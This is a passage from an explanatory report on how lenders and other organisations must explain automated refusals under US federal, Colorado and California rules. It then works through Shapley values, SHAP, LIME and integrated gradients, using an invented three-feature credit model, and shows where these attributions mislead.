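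In this example, the choice of method affects only the order of the reasons, since the lender can list all three. A lender whose model has a thousand features can list only a few, and its method determines which ones the applicant sees. The list also depends on how the lender groups features. If twenty features each describe some aspect of late payment and are ranked separately, none of them may come near the top, even though together they outweigh everything else.

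The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two scorecard methods. This test is hard to apply to a model with many interactions, because such a model does not give each feature separate points that can be compared with an average. Replacing one feature at a time works on such a model, but the commentary does not establish that the results are similar enough.

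### Guidance on complex models and its withdrawal

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, which states how it interprets the law, on lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It concluded that the law makes no exception for complexity, so a lender that couldn't give specific and accurate reasons could not use such a model for credit decisions. In a footnote, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders who rely on them must be able to check that the approximations are accurate.

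A second circular, issued in September 2023, covered the sample notice attached to Regulation B, which contains a checklist of common reasons such as "length of employment". The bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item when the real reason wasn't on the list. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable explanation. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought, the bureau expected more detail than "purchasing history".

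In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed in force, and applicants can still sue a lender that breaks them. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular therefore still seems correct. Regulation B requires specific reasons, the commentary requires accurate ones, and neither makes an exception for a lender whose model is hard to understand.

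The withdrawal matters more for how detailed a reason must be than for whether it must be accurate. A lender that ticks "insufficient income" when its model used the applicant's profession would still be giving an inaccurate reason. But a lender that used someone's shopping habits could now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is specific enough, since the commentary accepts a phrase as short as "length of residence". The 2023 circular was the clearest official rebuttal to that argument.

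### When Colorado's law applies

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services made on or after 1 January 2027. But most health-care providers and health insurers are exempt from its main duties except when they act as employers, and insurers that comply with an existing Colorado law on algorithms don't need to do more in their insurance business. Fraud prevention is also excluded, so a company that uses a system to block suspicious card payments would generally not have to give notice.

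The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the law can cover a decision that a person makes using a score.

The state's attorney general, who heads the Department of Law, can define this test further by regulation. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened that process in August. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the department offered two versions of the test. Under both, a score that relates to the person would be presumed influential if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome matched it, unless the organisation could show otherwise. If a loan officer at the invented lender saw the 42 and refused the application, the law would presumably apply. The lender could rebut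 the presumption with evidence that the officer had judged the application independently.

### What a Colorado notice would contain

An organisation covered by the law must send the person a notice within 30 days after an unfavourable decision. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to correct wrong data and ask for human review. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the system used.

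The Colorado statute doesn't explicitly require the notice to give reasons. That requirement comes from the Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Under the draft, a proper description of the decision includes the principal reasons for it. The department has a fair basis for this, since the legislature told it to write rules that give people "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. A business could still argue in court that the department had added a new duty instead of clarifying an existing one.

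Much of the August draft resembles the federal credit rules. An organisation couldn't cite its internal standards as the reason for a refusal, and it would have to disclose any factor that led to an automatic refusal. It would also break the rules if it couldn't explain how the system had used the person's data or accurately give the principal reasons. The draft would bring the main conclusion of the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular into Colorado law and apply it well beyond credit. An employer that buys a hiring tool would need to get those reasons from the vendor or work them out itself.

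The draft goes further than Regulation B on inferences and scores. If a principal reason for a decision was something the system inferred about a person from other data, the notice would have to identify both the inference and the data. In one of the draft's examples, an employer rejects a job applicant because of the socioeconomic status the system inferred from their employment history and location. Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender in a similar case might only have to name the factors it had scored. Naming the inference lets the applicant dispute it directly, which matters because it may be wrong even when the data behind it is correct.

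If a score was a principal reason, the person would receive the score and learn which data went into it. In another example from the draft, a tenant has to pay two months' rent as a deposit instead of one. The notice gives the tenant's risk score for property damage, 82 out of 100, and states that it was based on their rental history and credit score. It doesn't show how much each contributed. It also may not show whether 82 is unusual, although the draft allows landlords to add the range of possible scores or the most common results.

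The draft requires less detail for a reason to count as specific. It accepts "credit score and length of employment", and even "health condition information". Someone given the latter reason wouldn't know which condition the organisation had considered, or whether the record of it was correct.

Lenders may be able to avoid most of these additions. Under the statute, a credit notice that complies with federal law can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets the state's requirements. The August draft requires the lender to add the information about the system and the person's rights and to send the notice within 30 days of the decision, but it doesn't require the state's version of the principal reasons, which includes the score. The applicant with 42 points might therefore receive only the usual federal reasons and a link to more information, while a rejected tenant with the same problem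 would learn their score.

### What businesses and consumer groups object to

The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) makes the most detailed business objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. One objection is to the presumption, kept in the revised draft, that a matching score influenced the decision. A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, and the Chamber argues that the rule wrongly treats this agreement as influence.

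This is logically correct, since the 42 made no difference if the loan officer would have refused the applicant anyway. But the lender can keep evidence of how its officer decided, while the applicant has no way to find out. The revised draft also lets organisations rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation seems reasonable when failing to meet it means having to send a notice and offer a review.

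The Chamber also wants the department to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria people set in advance, such as eligibility cut-offs. That might make sense for a simple income limit, but a general exception would be hard to keep narrow, because most scoring models give the same result for the same data, and the lender chooses the cut-off. The invented lender could say that its whole model was a set of fixed criteria.

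Under the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, a person who asked for their data would receive both the data that went into the system and its final score, rank or inference about them. The Chamber fears that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. This would be easy for the invented lender's model, since eight letters from eight different kinds of applicant would reveal the complete table of scores. A model with hundreds of interacting features would take far more letters. The statute already lets organisations withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have withheld something, so a lender with a simple scorecard has some protection without a general ban on disclosing scores.

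Businesses and the department also disagree about how specifically organisations must identify the sources of their data. Both drafts would make organisations name each source, including particular data brokers, courts and former employers. The Chamber would prefer to name only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". That would be of little use to an applicant who needs to know which agency to contact to remove a stranger's late payment. The statute also lists "sources" separately from "categories", which supports the department's reading. The Chamber has a better case against the presumption that an organisation knows all its vendors' sources, because the statute limits the duty to information the organisation receives from the developer.

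Lenders had more mixed views. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) complained in July that the law was much broader than similar ones and risked duplicating federal rules, but in September it welcomed the draft's standards for when a federal credit notice would be enough. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, proposed letting businesses turn down requests for human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card refusals, if the notice clearly gave the criteria that led to the refusal. Clear criteria would help people find mistakes, but anyone who found one would still need someone to correct the decision.

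Consumer groups say the rules are too weak. In July, EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, and two other groups asked the department to close loopholes in the law. At the October hearing, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would still let organisations avoid responsibility for harm. But the groups called the rules for automated decisions a positive step.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, makes a more specific criticism in a comment on the October draft, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Telling a rejected job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives them nothing to investigate. If they learn that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, they can check the record or argue that another job should have counted. Thornhill also wants notices to separate the factors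 behind a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Both distinctions matter for the loan applicant. "Payment history" might be accurate, but "one payment more than 30 days late in March" would let the applicant see at once that the payment wasn't theirs.

This criticism also applies to federal credit notices, since Regulation B lets lenders name a factor without explaining what was wrong with it. A lender could easily provide the extra detail when the feature is a simple fact from a file. This would be harder when the feature combines many facts, and the lender might have to give the combined figure and a few of the facts that affected it most.

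### Whether the Colorado rules are final

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the notices by 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the attorney general had adopted the final version. Business groups had asked for more time, and Crenshaw proposed that the rules not bind anyone until at least twelve months after publication. The department kept the January date in its October draft but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

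If the final rules came late, the statute would still require organisations to send notices from January, but the duty to give principal reasons would depend on a broad reading of "plain language description". Either way, a person who received a poor notice couldn't sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the organisation acted knowingly or repeatedly.

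### California's right to ask how a decision was made

California's regulations under its consumer privacy law let people ask a business to explain an automated decision about them, but don't require a notice of reasons after a refusal. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the explanation must cover the system's purpose, how it processed the person's information, its output and how the business used that output. A person who asks can therefore get a fuller account than the Colorado statute guarantees. But to learn that they can ask, people depend mainly on a notice that the business gives before it uses the system.

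The right also applies to fewer decisions. It covers a system only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, cited this narrower threshold when it asked Colorado to narrow its own. A narrower test is easier for businesses to apply, but it excludes cases in which a person makes the final decision while giving the output a lot of weight.

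California's rules mostly exclude smaller businesses and nonprofits, while Colorado sets no minimum size. The California regulations cover lending in principle, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law governs. This exemption will usually cover a bank's loan applications, so the applicant with 42 points would probably have to rely on the federal notice.

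The right will be more useful to people looking for work. If a large California employer let software reject a candidate without anyone reading the application, the candidate could ask for the score and how the software produced it. The candidate would not have this right if a trained recruiter had considered the score alongside the application and had the power to overrule it. A Colorado employer whose recruiter did the same would still have to give the candidate a notice if the score had affected the outcome.

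## How each feature's contribution to one prediction is calculated

To name the main reasons for a refusal, a lender has to work out how much each feature contributed to the score. This is easy when the model is *linear*, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Without its interaction term, the invented lender's model would be linear, and low income would take off 5 points, high debts 10 and the late payment 8, regardless of the applicant's other features.

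*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, shows that SHAP reduces to this rule for a linear model with independent features. The rule also covers both scorecard methods in the official commentary on Regulation B. In the scorecard example, half of all applicants had a low income, so the low-income feature contributes −5 × (1 − 0.5) = −2.5 points relative to the average applicant, the same shortfall that the first method gave. The second method uses the same calculation with a different reference.

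The score from the lender's actual model is harder to divide among the features because income and debts interact. Replacing one feature at a time counts their 5-point interaction twice. Adding the features in one fixed order gives the right total, but assigns the 5 points to whichever of the two comes later. Low income lowers the score by 5 points if it comes before high debts and by 10 if it comes after them.

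An early method for decision trees calculated each feature's contribution using the order in which features appear in the tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which introduced Tree SHAP, tested this method on trees that give a high output only if several conditions all hold. The conditions mattered equally, but the method gave little or no credit to those near the top of the tree.

### The Shapley value

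The alternative is to average over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among members who may be worth more together than apart. When the method explains a prediction, the features take the place of the members and the change in the score takes the place of the earnings. For feature *i* out of *n* features, the Shapley value is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

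The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest are left out, which for now means set to the reference. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when feature *i* is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

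With three features there are six orders. A feature comes first in a third of them and last in a third, and it follows each of the other two alone in a sixth:

| Features already added | Weight | Adding low income | Adding high debts | Adding late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 70 → 65 (−5) | 70 → 60 (−10) | 70 → 62 (−8) |
| Low income only | 1/6 | | 65 → 50 (−15) | 65 → 57 (−8) |
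| High debts only | 1/6 | 60 → 50 (−10) | | 60 → 52 (−8) |
| Late payment only | 1/6 | 62 → 57 (−5) | 62 → 52 (−10) | |
| Both other features | 1/3 | 52 → 42 (−10) | 57 → 42 (−15) | 50 → 42 (−8) |
| **Weighted average** | | **−7.5** | **−12.5** | **−8** |

The calculation uses the scores of all eight possible applicants. The three contributions add up to −28, which takes the score from 70 to 42. The calculation splits the extra 5 points equally between low income and high debts. The late payment now ranks above low income, which ranked second when features were replaced one at a time.

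Shapley values have four properties:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference (*efficiency*).
- Two features that always have the same effect get the same contribution (*symmetry*).
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero (*dummy*).
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two (*additivity*).

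Shapley proved that no other method has all four properties, and the invented lender's formula shows why. The formula is a sum of pieces. In the piece −8L, income and debts have no effect, so they get nothing and the late payment gets all 8 points. In the piece −5(I × D), neither low income nor high debts has any effect without the other, so they are interchangeable and must share the 5 points equally. Because of additivity, the results for all the pieces can then be added up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, outlines the general proof, which breaks any such calculation into pieces of this kind.

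The equal split therefore comes from the symmetry property, not from the lender's policy. It also means the contributions don't work as a scorecard for other applicants. Someone using them that way would score an applicant whose only problem is high debts at 70 − 12.5 = 57.5 points and expect a refusal, but the model gives that applicant 60 points and approves the loan.

Reporting the interaction as a separate item would avoid the split. This is practical with three features, which form only three pairs, but 100 features form 4,950, as Yan, Machlanski and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026). They used SHAP to find the pairs that mattered for predicting falls among 245,614 patients, by checking whether a feature's contributions differed between groups, such as people under and over 65. They found 221 interactions, and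 adding these to a standard statistical model made it slightly better at ranking patients by risk. A list of that length is useful to someone building a model, but it is too long to include in a letter explaining a decision.

### What it means to leave a feature out

Most models can't run if a value such as income is missing. In the calculation above, the missing values came from the reference applicant. SHAP software often takes them from a set of past cases instead, runs the model once for each case and averages the outputs. The two usual ways to choose those cases can give quite different contributions.

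One way to fill in missing values is to draw them from the whole population. Suppose the lender's software has data showing that an applicant has a low income and no late payment, but has no data on debts. Such an applicant would score 65 without high debts and 15 points less with them. A fifth of all applicants have high debts, so the average score is 65 − 0.2 × 15 = 62. The second way is to draw only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already known. If three in ten low-income applicants have high debts, the average becomes 65 − 0.3 × 15 = 60.5. The lower figure attributes some of the effect of high debts to low income, because people with low incomes are more likely to have high debts.

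Shapley values can be *marginal* (also called interventional) or *conditional*. Marginal values measure how the output changes when the model's inputs change. Conditional values measure how the expected output changes when we learn a fact about the person. The two agree if the features are independent, but features in a credit file rarely are.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an extreme case to show how marginal and conditional values differ. In a loan version of this example, a model starts at 70 and deducts 5 points for low income. It ignores everything else in the lender's files, including whether the applicant rents. Half of all applicants have a low income, and they are exactly the people who rent. The average score is 67.5, and a low-income renter scores 65. Marginal values assign the whole difference of −2.5 to income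 and nothing to renting. Conditional values assign −1.25 to each, because learning that someone rents is as informative about their score as learning their income.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal values are right for explaining a model. They distinguish the facts about a person from the inputs to the software. Income and renting may be inseparable in the world, but one can still change either input alone and see what the software does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used the population draw as an easier approximation, which Janzing and colleagues consider better than the definition.

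This argument seems decisive for a refusal notice. Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually used, and conditional values could list renting as a reason even if the model ignored it. Conditional values are better suited to other purposes. For example, they pick up indirect influence, which an investigator may want to measure if they suspect that a model's scores track a characteristic it doesn't use directly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a long-running dispute over whether such influence should count.

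Both choices also have practical drawbacks. Conditional values require a second model of how the features relate to one another, which can itself be wrong. Marginal values require running the main model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage, and its outputs there may mean little. (Other ways in which attributions go wrong have a literature of their own.)

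*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third treatment for cases where one feature is known to cause another. If low income pushes people into debt, part of the effect of high debts is an indirect effect of low income, and the method reports this separately from income's direct effect. To use the method, a lender would have to know the causal relationships, and it would then be explaining the applicant's circumstances as well as the model.

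### Choosing the reference

The contributions also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose the comparison is with people who have low incomes but no other problems, and who therefore score 65. The applicant's prediction is still 42, but income now contributes nothing because it is the same on both sides, so it is no longer a reason for the score. Debts contribute −15, since they always combine with a low income in this comparison, and the late payment contributes −8.

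| Reference | Reference score | Low income | High debts | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 70 | −7.5 | −12.5 | −8 |
| Low income only | 65 | 0 | −15 | −8 |
| All applicants, on average | 63 | −4 | −11 | −6 |
| People who only just passed | 61 | −8.75 | −6.25 | −4 |

The third row uses the shares of applicants from the scorecard example and assumes that the three problems are independent. The last row uses that example's group of people who only just passed, half with only high debts and half with only a late payment. One can calculate the contributions against each half and average them. Against the first half, the contributions are −10 for income, 0 for debts and −8 for the late payment. Against the second half, they are −7.5 for income, −12.5 for debts and 0 for the late payment.

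Each row correctly answers a different question, so the lender should choose the one that fits what the applicant wants to know. An applicant who asks why they were refused is probably comparing themselves with people who were approved, so the first or last row is more suitable. The second row shows why the applicant did worse than other people with the same income, which could help someone who can't earn more but might reduce their debts. A refusal notice based only on that row would be misleading, because it would leave out a factor that lowered the applicant's score.

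A lender could also choose a reference to hide an awkward reason, and the applicant couldn't tell from the contributions alone. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes attributions to state the reference and how they treated missing features. This information would also help a reviewer check the reasons in a notice.

### From the formula to usable software

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every combination of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which already means a million combinations. Four widely used methods get around this limit in different ways:

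| Method | Inputs | Output | Cost per prediction | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | A model one can run, the case, reference cases | Estimated Shapley values | Typically hundreds of combinations, or more | Any |
| Tree SHAP | The trees, the case, sometimes reference cases | Exact Shapley values | Depends on the number and size of the trees | Decision trees and ensembles of them |
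| LIME | A model one can run, the case, a measure of closeness | Weights in a simple local formula | Typically 5,000 model runs | Any |
| Integrated gradients | The model's gradients, the case, a reference case | Contributions that add up to the difference from the reference | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Neural networks and other smooth models |

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method turns the problem into a regression, which is the ordinary statistical technique of fitting a formula to data. It has four steps:

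1. Choose a sample of feature combinations.
2. For each combination, keep the applicant's values for the features in it, fill in the rest from the reference cases, run the model and average the outputs.
3. Give the combination a weight.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, forcing it to match the reference score when no features are present and the applicant's score when all are.

The fitted coefficients are the contributions. The weight for a combination of *k* out of *n* features is (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. Combinations with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight. With ten features, for example, a combination of one gets 70 times the weight of a combination of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all the combinations gives exactly the Shapley values. In the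 invented lender's case, the six combinations that include some but not all of the features have equal weights, and the regression gives contributions of −7.5, −12.5 and −8.

With many features, the software can only sample the combinations, so the results are estimates and can change from one run to the next. *Explainable AI for Trees* measured how much computation is needed for stable estimates in a kidney disease model with 333 features. The paper's experiments on that model would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary contributions and more than three years for interactions. Newer versions choose their samples better, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) mentions one that uses leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point can affect a regression.

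A major advantage of Kernel SHAP is that it needs no access to the model's internals. An employer that rents a hiring tool could apply Kernel SHAP to it if the vendor allowed enough queries.

### Tree SHAP and its faster successors

Many credit and fraud models are ensembles of decision trees. In each tree, a case starts at the top and goes left or right at a series of tests, such as whether income is below some amount, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Because Shapley values are additive, one can calculate a feature's Shapley value for each tree separately and add up the results.

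Tree SHAP handles a missing feature by following both branches. If debts are missing and a fifth of the training cases at that point went down the high-debt branch, that branch's result gets a weight of one fifth and the other's gets four fifths. A slow version would repeat this for every combination of features, which for the payment-fraud system's 87 features would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ passes through each tree. Tree SHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking what share of the combinations of each size would reach each branch. At each leaf, it uses those shares to calculate how much the leaf's number adds to each feature's contribution.

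The running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in the largest tree and D the depth of the deepest. If the fraud system's 250 trees each had 64 leaves and six levels of tests, the calculation would take under 600,000 basic steps, and the result would have no sampling error.

Following both branches is a third way to treat missing features, between the population draw and the conditional draw. Suppose a tree tests income first and debts second. If debts are missing for a low-income applicant, the branch weights come only from low-income cases, as in the conditional draw. If income is missing, the weights come from everyone, even when debts are known. A tree that tests debts first does the reverse, so two trees that give every applicant the same score can produce different contributions. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this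 inconsistency in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, but note that this *path-dependent* version is the most widely used because it is fast and needs no reference data.

The other version, *background* SHAP, fills the gaps from a set of reference cases. It has a clearer meaning, but used to be slow because the software compared every applicant with every reference case. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced a faster method, WOODELF, which turns each leaf into a logical condition. In one example, a patient's prediction reaches a leaf worth 4 only if the age is the patient's own and the blood sugar comes from the reference case. A short formula then gives +2 to age and −2 to blood sugar, without trying the combinations. On data with 3 million cases to explain, 5 million reference cases and 127 features, the best earlier method took 44 minutes, while WOODELF took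 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor.

Wettenstein and colleagues sped up the path-dependent version by replacing the average over orders with an average over probabilities. Their method includes each of the other features with probability *p*, finds the average effect of adding the feature in question, and then averages that effect over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. In the invented lender's model, low income takes off 5 points, plus another 5 if high debts are present, so it takes off 5 + 5*p* points on average. Averaging over *p* gives 7.5, the same as before. For trees, the average effect is a smooth curve in *p*, and the researchers found that eight well-chosen points on it are enough to calculate the answer to the limit of the computer's precision.

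The time per tree therefore no longer grows much with depth. On 12 test models, the method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on ordinary processors, and up to 58 times as fast for interactions between pairs of features. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for building tree ensembles, have merged the version for ordinary processors into their code. Lenders that use XGBoost's built-in explanations will get it when they update the library.

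Faster methods have sometimes been less accurate. An earlier method, Linear TreeSHAP, can accumulate rounding errors, and according to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) its first version was even less stable. A developer can catch many such errors by checking that the contributions add up to the prediction. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses this test in its comparison of tree methods, which includes trees up to 100 levels deep. Developers accepted the risk of errors because Linear TreeSHAP is faster. In the same comparison, it took between 7 and 87 milliseconds per case on five sets of text data, while Tree SHAP took between 27 and 1,707.

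These gains make little difference to a lender explaining one refusal, but they matter more to a lender that wants to explain every decision as it makes it, or to check several million past decisions for reasons that shouldn't be there.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP came out. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. It creates variations of the case by switching some of its features off, runs the model on each and gives more weight to variations closer to the original. It then selects a small number of features and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the weighted error in imitating the original model *f*, π is the measure of closeness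 and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The user chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the user fits a formula to all eight of the invented lender's possible applicants, and each feature that differs from the actual applicant's cuts the weight to a quarter. The result is −9 for low income, −14 for high debts and −8 for the late payment. These add up to −31 instead of −28, and the formula gives the applicant 42.2 points instead of 42. The result matches the Shapley values if distance doesn't affect the weight, and approaches −10, −15 and −8, the same as replacing one feature at a time, if the weight falls extremely fast.

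LIME's numbers therefore describe how the score varies among cases near the applicant, and "near" can be defined in several ways. Lundberg and Lee observed that Kernel SHAP is essentially LIME with weights chosen so that the contributions have Shapley's properties. This is a good reason to prefer Kernel SHAP when the contributions need to add up to a total, such as the difference between 70 and 42. LIME's limit on the number of features is useful when someone wants only a short list.

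Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations. Explaining a prediction from an image model took about ten minutes. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle when a company charges for each one. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defaults as 500 extra queries for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME, and proposes a method that needs none. The method learns from recorded inputs and outputs, hiding a random selection of features each time and predicting the output from the rest.

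Rule of Thumb measures how informative a feature is about the output, which makes it closer to conditional Shapley values than to marginal ones. In one example, a model gave a 30-year-old a 23.5% chance of diabetes. According to SHAP, the person's age raised the prediction, but according to Rule of Thumb, it lowered it. Rule of Thumb suits an outside auditor who has only a company's past decisions. A lender that can run its own model has less reason to use it for refusal notices, because a feature can be informative about a score without having affected it.

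### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a quicker method, because software can easily calculate a network's *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. But the gradient at the applicant's own values isn't enough to measure each feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't zero.

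Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from the reference to the case. If *F* is the model, *x* the case and *x′* the reference, the contribution of feature *i* is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the features move in a straight line from their reference values to their actual ones. The software calculates the gradient at regular steps along this line, averages each feature's gradients and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. The contributions then add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the reference and actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and advise adding steps if it is further off.

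If the invented lender's three features could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient for low income would be −5 − 5α when all three had reached α. Integrated gradients average this along the line, which gives −7.5. The averages for debts and the late payment are −12.5 and −8, and all three match the Shapley values. The two methods don't always agree, though. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. The first input is smaller all along the line, so integrated gradients attribute the whole output to it. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output stays at zero until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

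They argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that the method is unique under four other sets of conditions. Like Shapley's proof, these results show what follows if a user accepts the conditions, and the user still has to choose a reference.

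The method doesn't suit decision trees, whose outputs jump at each test and are flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Choosing the reference also takes care. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the reference to explain a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The formula multiplies by each pixel's change from the reference, so a completely black pixel gets no credit, even if it is part of a lesion. In a loan file, setting everything to zero would describe a person with no income, no debts and no credit history, which is hardly a neutral reference. A lender could instead average the results over many real applicants as references, a variant called expected gradients, but would then have to decide which applicants to include.

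## When feature attributions mislead

Suppose the invented lender's refusal letters name only two reasons. High debts come first with either method, but the second reason differs. Shapley values put the late payment second, with 8 points against 7.5 for low income. Replacing one feature at a time puts low income second, with 10 points against 8 for the late payment. If the late payment was really someone else's, the letter would mention it only if the lender used Shapley values.

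The two methods differ only in how they treat the interaction between income and debts, so neither is wrong. This is easy to see with three features but much harder in a model with hundreds, where attributions can also mislead in other ways.

### Features that overlap

Suppose the lender starts buying files from two credit bureaus, A and B, and both files record the same late payments. The model now has two late-payment features, which have the same value for every applicant. It could spread the 8-point deduction over them in many ways:

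| Late payment in file A | Late payment in file B | Total |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | −8 |
| −4 | −4 | −8 |
| +12 | −20 | −8 |

All three versions give every applicant the same score, but their marginal Shapley values differ, matching the rows of the table. In the second version, each record contributes only −4, so both rank below low income, and a letter listing two reasons no longer mentions the late payment. In the third, the lender could tell the applicant that the late payment in file A had helped them. That would correctly describe the software, which would add 12 points for someone with a late payment in file A alone, but no such person exists.

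Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, for a class of step-shaped models with two features that always match. Marginal SHAP values reveal nothing about how such a model behaves on real cases, because they depend partly on its outputs for feature combinations that never occur. Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem, but they can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, as in the example of the low-income renter.

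*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make methods that give each feature its own number fail, even when the model is very simple. The paper's remedy is to give the whole group one number. This works well here because the two late-payment records together contribute −8 in every version. It is harder to apply when features overlap only partly. Income, rent and job title all carry some information about one another, so there is no obvious way to decide which features belong in a group.

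### Features that work together

Because of the interaction, the −7.5 for low income is an average that does not match the effect for any actual applicant. An average can also hide an effect completely.

Another lender might start at 70 points, take off 10 for high debts and 5 for a second credit card, and add 10 back for anyone who has both. An applicant with both scores 65. The card lowers the score by 5 if it is counted before the debts and raises it by 5 if it is counted after them, so its Shapley value is zero. The applicant might reasonably conclude that the card made no difference and cancel it, which would lower their score to 60.

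### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods on the same trained models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that they found substantially different attributions and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences.

Taking a vote among methods wouldn't settle these disagreements either. With the settings used earlier, LIME also ranks income second, making the vote two to one. But with a different measure of closeness, LIME would match the Shapley values and the vote would go the other way.

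When Kernel SHAP gives different answers on different runs, the lender can fix this by drawing more samples. Most other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, and the lender has to decide which one the letter should report. If the applicant wants to know how many points they would regain by getting the late payment removed, the lender can find out directly by replacing that one feature. If a reviewer wants an account of the whole 28-point gap with nothing counted twice, Shapley values are better.

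### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even if everyone used the same method, two good models could still give different reasons. Suppose a competitor of the invented lender uses this formula, with the same threshold of 60:

score = 70 − 6I − 7D − 10L

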